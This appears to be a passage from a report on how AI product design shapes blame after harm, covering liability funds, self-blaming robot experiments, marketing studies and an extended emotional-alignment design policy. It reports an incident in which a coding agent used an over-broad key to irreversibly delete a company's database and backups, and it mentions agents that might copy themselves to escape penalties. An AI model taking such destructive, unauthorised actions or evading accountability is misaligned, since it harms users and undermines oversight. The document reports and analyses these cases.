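List addresses the complaint that a machine cannot compensate anyone. He suggests that an AI system could be backed by assets, financial guarantees or insurance, so that it or its legal representatives could pay fines and compensation. Altehenger and Menges, who quote the proposal, point out that it leaves out blame. In this report's terms, List is mostly describing liability.

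*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) develops a similar idea. In Roman law, a slave owner could give a slave a separate fund, the *peculium*, to do business with, and the owner was liable only up to the value of the fund. The paper suggests a "digital peculium", under which an AI agent would need registered capital or insurance to cover the damage it might do. It focuses especially on agents with no identifiable owner. For example, an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers could keep running for years after its owner's death, and then harm someone. Maritime law offers a precedent, because a court can seize and sell a ship to pay a claim when its owners are out of reach.

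The scheme has practical problems. An AI agent facing a penalty might copy itself and continue under new credentials, so Leibo and colleagues want agents to have identities that they cannot easily discard. A cap on liability also protects the owner. If the fund is too small, the victim is not fully compensated while the owner keeps the profits, which is much the same problem as with Bryson's shell company.

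Neither proposal requires the machine to seem guilty. Courts seize ships even though ships cannot express remorse. Leibo and colleagues themselves warn that developers decide how human-like a system seems and have commercial incentives to make it seem more human. They expect such designs to cause conflict because some people will become attached to the machines and want to protect them.

### From blaming machines to building machines that invite blame

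People can have good reason to blame AI systems without anyone having reason to build systems that attract blame, just as they can have good reason to protest against a cruel dictator without anyone having reason to install one. In Altehenger and Menges's examples, pedestrians and diners also decide for themselves whom to blame, whereas a company that gives its product a remorseful voice makes a choice for every user in advance. That company may be the party that deserves the blame.

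The arguments do support a more limited design, in which the system receives blame and passes it on. For example, the customer whose website files the coding agent deleted might send the agent a furious message. The agent could record the message as a complaint, send it to the hosting company and the AI laboratory, and later report what a human reviewer decided to change. If the hosting company had insured against the agent's mistakes, the agent could also open a claim. The customer could then protest immediately, the complaint might change how the agent behaves, and there would be insurance money to pay for the damage. An apology like the one xAI's chatbot Grok posted does none of this by itself.

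This design also gives opponents of human-like machines most of what they want, because it directs the user to the companies. The remaining disagreement is about whether the system should speak as if it were at fault.

### Experiments with machines that blame themselves

Companies have a commercial reason to let their products take the blame, since people seem to like it. In *Critic, compatriot, or chump?*, Groom, Chen and colleagues (2010) asked participants to teach a robot their personal preferences. The robot did badly and then blamed either the participant, the team or itself. Participants reacted very negatively when it blamed them, and preferred the robot that blamed itself to the other two.

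In *It's (Not) Your Fault! Blame and Trust Repair in Human-Agent Cooperation*, Buchholz, Kulms and Kopp also asked who was responsible. Thirty-six people, mostly students, played a game resembling Tetris with an on-screen character called Sam. The researchers arranged for every team to fail. For half the participants, Sam looked regretful, said it was "somehow responsible", explained that it had caught a virus, and apologised. For the others, it looked angry and told them the defeat was their fault.

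Participants rated the apologetic Sam as more trustworthy than the angry version, at 3.81 out of 5 against 2.55, and were much keener to play with it again. But Buchholz and colleagues found no significant difference in whom participants held responsible, and about half said that they and Sam were equally responsible. An apology may therefore make people like a machine more without changing their view of who was at fault, although a moderate effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 36. The study also had no version in which Sam accepted blame without apologising, so the separate effect of the apology is unclear. Participants could choose only Sam, themselves or both, so the study did not test whether the apology shielded Sam's programmers from blame.

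In *I think you are doing a bad job!*, van der Hoorn, Neerincx and de Graaf (2021) tested whether it matters if the machine's self-blame is accurate. Sixty participants played a counting game with Pepper, a humanoid robot that an experimenter secretly controlled from behind a screen. Each team learned that it had come sixth, and saw whether the robot or the human had scored higher. Pepper then said either "I think I am doing a bad job" or "I think you are doing a bad job". For half of the participants in each group, the scores contradicted Pepper's statement.

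Participants found Pepper friendlier and more trustworthy when it blamed itself, and were more willing to work with it again, but they did not think it more reliable at the task. Almost everyone it blamed was indignant, while a few of those who heard it blame itself said "awww". Whether the blame was accurate made no significant difference overall.

Van der Hoorn and colleagues suggest that people may like self-blame even more when it is false, but the evidence for this is weak. The relevant statistical interaction was significant only for how human-like Pepper seemed, and fell just short of significance for friendliness. Participants may also have been more impressed by a robot that played better than they did. Pepper's self-blame was false, and its blame of the participant accurate, when Pepper had outscored the participant, so the interaction compares games in which Pepper scored higher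 with games in which it scored lower.

A company that had read these studies might have its product take the blame for everything, including users' own mistakes. Apart from whether that would be manipulative, there is little evidence that it would please users more than honest self-blame. The studies also had no condition in which the machine blamed nobody, so some of the apparent benefit of self-blame may only reflect users' dislike of being blamed.

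### Whether blaming a robot is a mistake

Some philosophers object that blaming robots is both irrational and morally wrong in itself. Blame, like resentment, forgiveness and punishment, is rational only towards targets that meet certain conditions, and robots do not meet them. As robots take over roles that only people used to fill, blaming robots could damage moral practices we have good reason to preserve.

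The best reply is that blame need not involve resentment. Altehenger and colleagues defend a kind of blame that consists of a negative moral assessment and disapproval. It is rational to disapprove of a taxi for valuing speed above human life if it does have those priorities. As for the charge that such blame is wrong, blaming the innocent is normally wrong because it harms them, and blame does not harm the taxi. Blaming the taxi could still be wrong because of the effects on people, for instance if it let a careless manufacturer escape blame or made people harsher towards each other. Kant gave a similar reason for treating animals well. These effects depend on the circumstances, so they do not show that blaming a robot is always wrong.

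The reply depends on the claim that a machine can be blameworthy in the limited sense, since Altehenger and colleagues accept that blame is unfitting if its target is not blameworthy, much as amusement is unfitting if a joke is not funny. The reply also covers less than a designer might want. It justifies a pedestrian's disapproval of a self-driving car's priorities, but not a chatbot's request for its user's forgiveness, because forgiveness is a response to resentment, which this account of blame leaves out.

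## The case for designs that reduce blame

The arguments so far have been about who should be blamed. Some people think there is often too much blame, whoever receives it, and that designers should try to reduce it. After a collision, for example, a self-driving car could calmly report that a sensor failed and that help is on its way, without apologising or naming anyone. Companies have an obvious interest in designs like this, but there are also reasons to adopt them that are unrelated to profit.

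### Blame and the adoption of self-driving cars

In *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles* (2017), Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan argue that self-driving cars will deliver their benefits only if the public can overcome certain psychological obstacles, including overreaction to accidents. In *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), they write that the first deaths involving self-driving cars pushed manufacturers and regulators to decide how mature the technology must be before large numbers of the cars go on the road. They call the public's safety demands "extreme".

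If outrage after an automated car crashes keeps buyers away or leads a regulator to halt a rollout, people go on driving themselves, and some die in crashes that an automated car would have avoided. Nobody can identify these victims, so the public is likely to be angrier about a pedestrian killed by an automated car. A designer who accepts this reasoning might write the car's messages after a crash to provoke as little anger as possible. But the reasoning doesn't by itself justify that choice, because giving people better information is another way to deal with an overreaction.

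The reasoning also leaves out one of the effects of blame, which is to put pressure on manufacturers to make their cars safer. An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that human driving would cause 100 deaths a year in some region, and full automation would cause 50. Suppose also that deaths depend only on how much of the driving is automated. If *s* is the automated share and *A* is the number of deaths under full automation, then

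deaths = 100 × (1 − *s*) + *A* × *s*.

| Automated share of driving | Deaths a year if *A* = 50 | Deaths a year if *A* = 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90 | 95 |
| 40% | 80 | 90 |
| 100% | 50 | 75 |

If less blame raises the automated share from 20% to 40%, deaths fall from 90 to 80. But if manufacturers also become less careful because the public is less angry, and *A* rises to 75, deaths stay at 90. The number of lives saved is the automated share multiplied by the safety advantage, 100 − *A*, so doubling the share saves no additional lives if the advantage halves. The harm from manufacturers being less careful also grows with adoption. With full automation, the region would have 25 more deaths every year than if they had stayed as careful as before.

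The example doesn't show how strong either effect is. Defenders of designs that reduce blame can point out that regulators, insurers and courts also press manufacturers to be careful, and may judge a crash better than an angry public does. This argument is weaker if those institutions would be less strict without public complaints.

### Reporting mistakes without fear of punishment

Blame can also make people hide their mistakes, so aviation offers some protection to those who come forward. American pilots, for instance, can report their own errors to a confidential scheme run by NASA, and the regulator generally does not penalise an unintentional violation that a pilot has reported promptly. In return, the industry learns about dangerous situations that pilots might otherwise not have reported.

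The same reasoning applies to people who work with AI. A nurse who followed a bad dosage recommendation may keep quiet if she expects the blame, and the hospital will then go on using the faulty system. The reasoning may even apply to AI systems that learn from users' anger, so a developer would have reason to make sure that training does not penalize its coding agent for admitting that it deleted a file.

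Aviation protects people who report safety problems in exchange for their reports. This protection does not excuse the manufacturer or require passengers to feel calm about the airline. Killoran and Park (2026) note in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* that aviation investigators can rarely trace everything that led to an outcome, yet can still assign responsibility for people's decisions about design, deployment and governance. The comparison with aviation therefore supports protecting nurses and pilots who speak up. It gives much less support to an interface that soothes customers, because soothed customers are likely to report less.

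### Choices that nobody should have to answer for

John Danaher, who described the retribution gap, has also argued, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), that some responsibility gaps are welcome. The paper concerns decisions in which two obligations conflict and neither cancels the other. For example, a doctor has two patients, aged 80 and 50, and can save only one. Whichever she picks, she fails someone she had a duty to help. Danaher follows the philosopher Bernard Williams in comparing this to a conflict of desires. Someone who wants to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York, and chooses Aruba, still wishes they could have gone to New York.

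According to Danaher, people cope with such choices in three ways, all of which have costs.

- They can persuade themselves that the choice was not tragic ("illusionism"). This spares them distress but depends on ignoring the truth.
- They can accept the choice as theirs and live with it ("responsibilisation"). This develops moral character, but it also exposes them to guilt and to blame from people who would have chosen differently.
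- They can hand the choice to someone else ("delegation"). The burden then falls on that person. Danaher's example is Facebook's content moderators, who look at traumatic material so that other users don't have to.

Delegating a terrible choice to a machine can spare people the suffering of making it, and as far as we know, the machine does not suffer in their place. People get the full benefit only if they accept that nobody has to answer for the result. If everyone still held the doctor who delegated the choice responsible, she would carry the burden again.

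Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices and to systems we have good reason to rely on. He also warns that people who delegate too often may lose the ability to make moral decisions. A review in the legal journal Jotwell notes that he is more concerned with moral responsibility than legal liability, so a hospital might still have to pay.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegating a decision does not remove responsibility for it. If a hospital's managers let a machine divide the budget between treatments, they remain as responsible for the outcome as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that the decision to delegate can be blameless even if the outcome is bad. Two farmers who take a dispute over a field to an arbitrator, for instance, are not responsible for where the arbitrator sets the boundary. He adds that people often should not be blamed for tragic choices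 even when they make those choices themselves.

That last reply makes the machine seem unnecessary, because if the doctor deserves no blame in any case, we could simply stop blaming doctors. Danaher answers that our habits of blame are stubborn and that machines might be "the disruptive force we need" to break them. This prediction about how people will react may be wrong. Danaher himself cites Elish's moral crumple zones as a warning that people can end up blaming whoever was using the machine.

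Another objection is that companies will use the argument to avoid responsibility. Rubel and colleagues call this "agency laundering" and give the example of Facebook, which pointed to the complexity of its algorithm after the discovery of anti-Semitic advertising categories. Danaher accepts that some organisations would falsely claim to face a tragic choice. He wants organisations to justify that claim openly before they delegate the choice, and suggests that social insurance funds could compensate people for unexpected harm without making any individual liable.

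Danaher comes closest to recommending a design when he discusses transparency. A system that states its trade-offs explicitly returns the burden to the people who approved them, so he thinks an opaque system may sometimes be better. This is the weakest part of his case, because a family whose relative was refused a ventilator could not tell whether the system had made a painful choice or had misread the patient's age. The hospital could spare its doctors the choice without hiding the reasons, for example by having an independent panel set the criteria and check how the system applies them.

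Most failures of AI products are not tragic choices. The coding agent that deleted a customer's website files, for example, did not have to sacrifice one obligation to meet another. Danaher's argument is a reason to go easy on people who must allocate scarce ventilators, but not on a company whose product made an avoidable mistake.

### How customers judge a brand after an algorithm's error

Marketing research suggests that a company can benefit when people blame a mistake on a machine. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, ran a series of experiments in which participants learned that either an algorithm or a person had made the same mistake. In most of the experiments, participants treated the brand less harshly when the algorithm had made the mistake.

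| What went wrong | Participants | Measure | Algorithm's error | Human error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A charity appeal blamed Covid-19 on a "Chinese virus" | 157 | Donation through the company, out of 150 cents | 20.7 cents | 7.8 cents |
| A website gave poor couples bad financial advice | 233 | Pieces of careers advice participants wrote for the site | 3.19 | 2.49 |
| Survey software lost the participant's typing | 177 | Share willing to do the task again | 64.3% | 42.1% |
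| A carmaker recalled 4.8 million vehicles | 251 | Rating of the brand (higher is better) | 4.59 | 4.17 |

Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi propose that people hold an algorithm less responsible because they see less agency in it. In the recall experiment, participants rated the algorithm lower than the employees on both agency and responsibility, but these ratings explained only part of the difference. Participants also rated the responsibility of whatever had caused the error, not that of the company that chose to use it. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi acknowledge that they did not separate blame for the algorithm, its designer and the company, so although participants judged the brand more favorably, the results don't show whether they blamed anyone else more.

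The advantage disappeared when the algorithm had a human name. In an experiment with 372 people, an investment company lost its customers' money because of an error by an unnamed algorithm, an algorithm called "Charles", or a financial manager. The brand's average rating was 4.25 for the unnamed algorithm, 3.74 for Charles and 3.63 for the manager. Participants could also donate up to $5 to a food charity through the company, and offered an average of $2.05, $1.60 and $1.57 respectively. But they were hardly more inclined to say that a human had caused the error when the algorithm had a name, so it isn't clear that the name worked by making the algorithm seem human.

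Participants were also no more lenient towards the brand after an algorithm's error than after a human's if the algorithm used machine learning or if customers had interacted with it. When the task was judging applicants' personalities, which is more subjective than comparing test scores, participants rated a university lower after its algorithm made an error than after its staff did. A modern chatbot often has a name, uses machine learning and holds conversations, so the leniency that Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi measured may not extend to it.

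These results complicate the worry that companies make products seem human to escape blame. At least in these experiments, a company would have protected its brand better with a nameless algorithm. People who want users to blame companies also favour that design, so removing a human name does not guarantee that users will turn their attention to the people in charge.

In another experiment, 368 people read about the car recall and the carmaker's plan to prevent another. When an algorithm had caused the recall, they rated the brand 4.71 if it promised more technological supervision, but 4.13 if it promised more supervision by managers. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi therefore advise companies not to publicise human supervision of their algorithms, although they say it "may actually be effective in fixing the algorithm". A company that followed this advice would hide a useful safeguard because customers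 react badly to it. In *When Algorithms Go Bad*, a summary for marketers, they call people's greater forgiveness of algorithms a "silver lining".

The experiments don't show how people react to a fatal crash. They left out disasters with dozens of deaths, and Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi expect reactions to those to be extremely negative whether or not the error was human. But the results are a reason to doubt that people overreact to machines in general. Anyone who wants to reduce blame on the grounds that it is excessive has to show that it is excessive for the product in question.

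### Bad news from a machine

A company can also use AI to deliver decisions that customers will dislike. Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2022), in *Bad News?*, compared reactions to offers from an AI agent and from a human. People were more satisfied with a worse-than-expected offer, and more likely to buy, if it came from the AI, but they reacted more favourably to a human when the offer was better than expected. Garvey and colleagues think this is because people see neither selfishness nor kindness in a machine. They recommend using AI in situations such as unexpectedly high prices, rejections, product defects and service failures.

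Garvey and colleagues give the example of an Uber customer who takes a ride downtown and is then offered the trip home at triple the price. The software that sets the price has no selfish intentions, but Uber decided to let it charge more when it can, so a customer who concludes that nobody is being selfish may be wrong. The researchers call this a "blind spot" and ask whether it is appropriate to use AI to get around people's resistance to poor offers. They hope that publicising the effect will help consumers, but they also advise managers on how to use it. UTS, the Australian university where Kim worked, was still passing on that advice to marketers in 2026.

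Later findings are mixed. In *When AI Is the Bearer of Bad News*, Chao and Choi report that people accept bad news more readily if an AI made the decision. TechRound describes a University College Dublin experiment in which participants could accept or reject a real offer of 10 cents, and were more willing to take a poor deal from a machine. But according to Digital Journal, a University of Texas study led by Gizem Yalcin Williams found that people feel the same about bad news whoever delivers it.

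These findings may be compatible, because a person can be just as upset by a decision and still be less inclined to challenge it. The second effect is probably worth more to a company, because a customer who feels bad but accepts a refusal does not appeal, ask for a refund or tell a regulator.

### What public blame can reveal

Killoran and Park argue that companies and researchers are wrong to treat blame merely as something to manage. They agree that AI systems cannot be responsible for anything, and that blaming them can shield the people in charge. But they think public blame is evidence about what went wrong, even if people direct it at the AI system.

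They illustrate this with a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth. In 2023, the families of deceased patients alleged that an algorithm called nH Predict had denied care that doctors had approved. The families also alleged that the company knew the tool was wrong 90% of the time and kept using it because fewer than 1% of patients would appeal. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision.

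Killoran and Park distinguish three kinds of blame, each suggesting a different failure. The complaints below are invented, but people in a dispute like this one could make them.

- **Ignorance.** A daughter says, "Nobody could tell us why the computer refused." People who blame a system because they cannot understand it are pointing to a lack of transparency, and the company should look at how it explains decisions.
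- **Diminished control.** A doctor says, "I approved the treatment and the system overruled me." This suggests that the design has taken authority away from someone who should have it. An explanation would not be enough, and the company may need to give people a real power to intervene.
- **Condemnation.** A neighbour says, "No program should be allowed to cut off a dying man's care." Here the complaint is that the outcome crossed a moral line. Making the algorithm more accurate would not answer it, because the neighbour objects to using it for this purpose at all.

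A soothing message could make all three people less likely to speak up. The insurer would then not learn that its explanations are poor, that its doctors feel powerless and that the public objects to the whole arrangement. It would also find it harder to measure its progress, because better messages could reduce complaints even if the decisions had not improved. If the families' allegations are true, the low number of appeals was part of the problem.

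Killoran and Park's article is an opinion piece and does not test how often public blame leads investigators to a real fault. Public blame can mislead. The Reddit users who blamed the programmer for losing his own files were responding partly to their own ideas about backups, and somebody who says "the algorithm is biased" may be wrong. People who never learn that an algorithm was involved can't blame it, however badly it treats them. Companies should treat blame as a reason to investigate, but not expect the number of angry messages to match the seriousness of the fault.

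A design can reduce blame without losing information about errors. A hospital could promise not to discipline nurses who report a bad recommendation, and an insurer could put a simple appeal form directly under a politely worded refusal. Whether such a design deserves the comparison with aviation depends largely on whether more reports reach someone who can act on them.

### When the company also profits

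If a carmaker says it softens its crash messages to save lives, the softening is not wrong just because it also sells more cars. A vaccine manufacturer profits when it tells people truthfully that its vaccine is safe, and the public is better off for knowing. The Association for Psychological Science made a similar point about Shariff and colleagues' work in *Self-Driving Cars Face Psychological Speed Bumps*, writing that finding metaphors that "click" with the public would serve drivers, car companies and policymakers.

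But the interests of carmakers and the public can differ, as in the invented example. If the automated share doubles while *A* rises from 50 to 75, the region still has 90 deaths a year. The carmakers have twice as much business, and may have saved money on safety as well. They would therefore have reason to soften the messages even if doing so saved no lives. They also know more than anyone else about how safe their cars are, so it is hard for outsiders to check whether the public interest is their real reason.

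The public-interest reason for reducing blame is more convincing when the method works only if the company's claim is true. A carmaker could publish its crash record next to that of human drivers on the same roads, and let an independent body check the figures. People who see that the cars are safer then have good reason to be less angry, and reason to blame the carmaker more if its record gets worse. A calm voice after each crash would go on soothing them even if the record got worse.

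## The case for designs that make blame match actual fault

Under the last of the four positions, every design that affects blame should meet the same standard as the published crash record. A designer may change whom users blame, or how much, only if the change brings their blame closer to what each party deserves. The design should help users see when the developer was careless and when they were careless themselves.

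### A policy about users' emotions

The closest model for this position is the Emotional Alignment Design Policy, which Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza first proposed in 2015. Schwitzgebel and Sebo develop it in detail in *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* (2025), holding that designers should build AI systems so that users' emotional reactions fit the systems' capacities and moral status. An entity has moral status if it matters for its own sake. We owe good treatment to a cat itself, but any duty we have to treat a car well is to its owner.

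A design can fail in three ways:

- **The reaction is too strong ("overshooting").** A parent feels so attached to a chatbot companion that they buy it luxury features with money their child needs for emergency dental care.
- **The reaction is too weak ("undershooting").** A company houses a sentient system with human-like interests in a bland box. The system wants to live, but can only display "Deleting the program will cancel all ongoing tasks. Continue? Y/N."
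- **The reaction is of the wrong kind ("hitting the wrong target").** A company trains sentient assistants that want rest to express satisfaction at working 168 hours a week, so users are pleased for them when they should feel sorry.

The policy concerns what an AI system is like and how much it matters morally, not who is at fault for a harm. Schwitzgebel and Sebo mention blame only in an aside. They write that if a baby spills juice on your rug, you may reasonably feel frustrated but not resentful, because a baby cannot yet reason ethically about the consequences of its actions. They also suggest that designers may need a wider "attitudinal alignment design policy" that covers emotions, beliefs and other attitudes. That leaves room for a policy about blame, but it would extend their proposal, and they do not defend it themselves.

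### Extending the policy to blame

Under the extended policy, designers should try to bring the amount of blame users assign to each party involved in a harm close to the amount that party deserves. Because blame is not a fixed total, a message could lead users to blame the AI system exactly as much as it deserves and still blame the operator too little.

Users can also blame the wrong party, which gives one party too much blame and another too little. Or they can use the wrong kind of blame, such as resenting a coding agent as if it had deleted their files out of spite.

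In the web-hosting example, the agent followed a shortcut out of the test folder and deleted the customer's real files. Who deserves blame depends on facts the example doesn't specify.

| If it turns out that | More blame belongs to |
|---|---|
| The AI laboratory knew that its agent followed shortcuts out of folders, and released it anyway | The developer |
| The hosting company let the agent delete files anywhere in the account, although the task needed only one folder | The operator |
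| The approval screen showed a shortcut to the live website, and the customer clicked through without reading | The customer |
| Everyone took reasonable care | Possibly nobody |

If both companies were careless, the agent's apology and the reminder that the customer clicked "approve" both misplace the blame. But if the customer ignored a clear warning, a notice that mentions only the companies is also inaccurate.

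A true statement may not be enough, because people's emotions can differ from their beliefs. Schwitzgebel and Sebo imagine a machine with an expressive face and a label that reads "I am not sentient". Users may believe the label and still feel that the machine has feelings. Similarly, an agent could apologise in a trembling voice while the deletion notice names both companies. The customer might know that the companies were at fault but direct all their anger, or pity, at the agent.

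Schwitzgebel and Sebo allow designers to correct for a known bias. If a chatbot tends to seem more human than it is, its developer can tone down the human-like features so that users react appropriately. By the same reasoning, a hosting company that knew its customers blamed themselves too readily could put its own permission settings at the top of the notice. Schwitzgebel and Sebo are more cautious about producing a reaction that is useful but doesn't fit the facts. They say this is arguably a kind of deception, and leave open whether it is ever justified.

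### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The database was hosted by Railway, a cloud provider. When PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had "violated every principle I was given", according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

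Railway's own account adds other causes. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent found a digital key on the user's machine that gave it access to everything in the account. People who deleted a database through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent sent its command through a different route, where deletion was immediate and had no undo.

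The confession that Crane published mentions neither the powerful key nor the missing undo. A reader who knew only the confession would blame the agent too much and Railway too little. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reported that Crane himself emphasized the surrounding systems more than the model's decisions. But Crane runs a software company, and a customer who knew less about databases might have had only the agent's account to rely on.

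### Whether a neutral design is possible

The usual objection to a designer who wants only to report the facts, without influencing blame, is that every design has some influence. The legal scholar Sunstein (2024) makes this point about "choice architecture", the arrangement of the setting in which people choose. Any store puts some products where people see them first, and any website's design affects what people choose. Similarly, an error message has to mention some parties and omit others. If the screen shows no message, the customer still sees the computer in front of them and remembers clicking "approve".

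Experimental evidence suggests that leaving the developer out of a notice could make the user look worse. Carro (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people to judge chains of events in which an AI system contributed to a harm. Participants saw the developer as an important cause despite its distance from the outcome, and this made them see the user, but not the AI, as less of a cause. These results concern causes, and blame may behave differently.

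Critics of choice architecture accept that every setting affects people, but they see a moral difference between a setting that nobody planned and one that somebody arranged to change behaviour. In *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, Ivanković and Moles (2025) reply with the example of Carolyn, who manages a school cafeteria and can predict fairly well what customers will choose under any layout, including the existing one. When a customer complains that she is manipulating him, she answers that she has to pick some layout and knows roughly what each one will do.

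Ivanković and Moles contrast Carolyn with "Naïve Bill", who understands the effects of only one layout. Bill could avoid acting on that knowledge, so the customer has a fair complaint if he uses it. Later, staff who know nothing about these effects accidentally recreate Carolyn's layout, and an expert called James takes over and leaves it in place. They think James is just as accountable for its effects as Carolyn was. Once managers can predict the effects of every option, the fact that nobody designed a layout does not make it morally better.

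A large company that has tested its error messages on thousands of customers is in Carolyn's position, so it cannot defend "An error occurred" by pointing out that the message was already there. A small company with no such data may be closer to Bill's position, or may not know the effect of any message.

This argument shows that companies are accountable for effects they can predict, but not that they must steer users towards accurate blame. Ivanković and Moles say explicitly that it is neutral about the direction in which a designer should influence people. A further principle is needed to settle which effects are acceptable. It could be a duty to make users' blame accurate or, more modestly, a duty not to mislead them.

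The duty to make blame accurate and the duty not to mislead often require the same thing. If tests show that customers who read "You approved this action" wrongly conclude that the approval screen mentioned their live files, the company has to change the message under either duty, and the change will affect whom customers blame. The duties require different things when two messages are both true and complete. Suppose one notice lists the hosting company first and another lists the AI laboratory first, and customers put slightly more blame on whichever comes first. A company with a duty to make blame accurate would have to work out which order produces more accurate blame. A company with a duty not to mislead could use either order, or vary it at random, provided it did not choose the order to protect itself.

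The modest duty is easier to justify because it doesn't require the company to know how much blame everyone deserves. It also fits the political philosopher John Rawls's distinction between neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect, which *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) summarises. Rawls thought neutrality of effect impossible. A hosting company can't write a notice that has no effect on blame, but it can avoid trying to favour anyone and use the same template whoever seems to be at fault.

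*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher et al., 2025) argues that an AI system cannot be politically neutral, even by staying silent, but that developers can approximate neutrality. In tests of nine language models on 7,314 political queries, refusing to answer was perfectly safe but not very useful, while presenting several reasonable views was fair but risked giving people too much to read. Error messages may involve the same trade-off. "An error occurred" is like a refusal, while a notice that describes every party's contribution may be so long that customers skip it.

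### Who decides what each party deserves

Freire and colleagues object that the Emotional Alignment Design Policy assumes we can assess an AI system's moral standing with reasonable confidence. Extending the policy to blame requires even more judgments, because it means assessing every party's fault.

People disagree about who is at fault even when they have the same facts. In one case that Nguyen and colleagues gave mock jurors, an AI system deleted the business data of someone who had ignored two emails recommending backups. One juror assigned 65% of the fault to the AI and none to the company behind it, reasoning that the company wasn't directly involved in the deletion. Another assigned the AI 35% and pointed out that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it.

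In another case, about a leaked manuscript, three jurors first divided the blame identically, giving 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the blame again. This time the three jurors gave the company 55%, 47% and 30%.

Jurors were more consistent about who deserved more blame than about how much. They had said whether each party helped cause the harm, should have prevented it and could have prevented it. When these answers counted more heavily against one party than another, jurors gave that party at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons. But when the answers were identical for two parties, their shares of fault were within ten percentage points only 37% of the time. A designer could therefore reasonably hope to help users see who was more at fault,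 but has little basis for aiming at an exact amount. The jurors' answers also show only whom people blame, and most people could be wrong about who deserves it.

Schwitzgebel and Sebo suggest that when experts disagree about an AI system's moral status, the design should make users appropriately uncertain rather than confident that the system has some intermediate status. Applied to blame, this means that when nobody knows whether the laboratory or the hosting company was at fault, a notice should say that the cause is still unknown rather than imply that they are equally at fault.

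Companies could also clarify responsibility before anything goes wrong. In *AI systems must not confuse users about their sentience or moral status*, Schwitzgebel argues that developers should avoid, as far as possible, creating systems whose moral standing is unclear. A similar precaution for blame would be to tell customers which company sets the agent's permissions and who is supposed to keep backups.

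### Companies judging their own case

The company that writes the message is usually one of the parties that may be at fault. Schwitzgebel and Sebo warn that some companies have an incentive to increase users' emotional engagement and others to reduce it. The incentive is simpler with blame, since almost every company would prefer the fault to be someone else's.

Railway's post about PocketOS is fairly candid by these standards. Abdelwahab admits that the screen for creating keys did not make it obvious which one to choose, and that deletion should have been reversible. But the title begins "Your AI", which presents the agent as the customer's, and Railway published the post after Crane had publicly criticised the company.

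The two sides also disagree about whether Crane could have limited the key's access, which affects how much of the blame is his. According to Abdelwahab, Railway already offered keys with narrower access, so Crane's company could have used one. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, writes that he created the key only to manage web addresses, had no warning that it could delete a database, and could not have restricted its access. If Railway had written an automatic message that aimed to match blame to fault, the message would have settled this dispute in Railway's favour before Crane could reply.

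Some facts were not available to anyone at first. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still did not know whether Railway could recover the data, and restored a backup that was three months old. Railway's interface made the newer backups look unavailable, but Railway also kept disaster backups elsewhere and eventually recovered everything. An honest message in the first minute could have reported the deletion, but not how serious the loss was or who deserved blame for it.

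### Users who disagree with the verdict

A customer may know all the facts and still disagree with the designer about who is to blame. For example, she may think that a company that sells an agent should take the blame for whatever the agent does, even if the customer ignored a warning. Many people share this moral view, and a company that kept adjusting its messages until she gave it up would be treating a moral disagreement as a design fault.

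Schwitzgebel and Sebo, discussing a similar worry about paternalism, suggest that a state might let adults buy clearly labeled AI systems that provoke unfitting emotions but prohibit selling them to children. In the case of blame, respect for users suggests that designers should correct false beliefs about what happened and let users decide how much each fact matters. When a company's well-meant influence becomes manipulation is a separate question. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, notes that even influence with a good aim is objectionable if it bypasses people's reasoning.

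### Stating causes without a verdict

These difficulties favour a notice that describes what happened and who controlled what, but does not say who is to blame. After the hosting agent's mistake, it might read:

> The agent deleted 312 files. Of these, 290 were outside the test folder, and the agent reached them through a shortcut. The approval screen mentioned only test files. The hosting company set the agent's permissions, and the AI laboratory built the model. We do not yet know why the agent followed the shortcut.

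This notice still influences blame. The sentence about the approval screen helps the customer, and a company that wanted to look better could leave it out. But the customer can check and dispute each sentence, which is harder with an apology or an overall verdict. The company can also update the notice when it learns more.

To make checking possible, the company should save the approval screen as the customer saw it, the agent's permissions, who set them, and what the agent read before it acted, as well as a log of the customer's click. Klenk suggests that AI systems could help clarify responsibility by disclosing the assumptions and constraints behind their outputs. An explanation that an agent writes afterwards is weaker evidence, because it may reflect the conversation more than what caused the action. Cursor, for example, produced its confession in answer to a question from a man who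 had just lost his database.

Having an outside body examine the record could remove the worst conflict of interest, but outsiders also choose what to emphasise. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, refers to the agent's "autonomous decision" and reports significant data loss, but does not mention that Railway recovered the data. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page says that the agent "reportedly" deleted the database, and lists Railway's software as one of the systems involved. Both bodies catalogue incidents rather than investigating them as an air accident board would. A full investigation also costs too much for one customer's lost files, so a complaints service that can demand the log may be the realistic option for small cases.

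### Where the four positions disagree

The file-deletion example brings out the differences between the positions if we vary who was at fault.

| Position | The hosting company gave the agent too much access | The customer ignored a clear warning | Everyone took reasonable care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct blame at people and companies | Name both companies and what each controls | Still name the companies, because they can explain and repair | Name the companies for the same reason |
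| Let the system accept some blame | The agent takes the complaint and passes it on | The agent still takes the complaint | The agent may be the only party left to blame |
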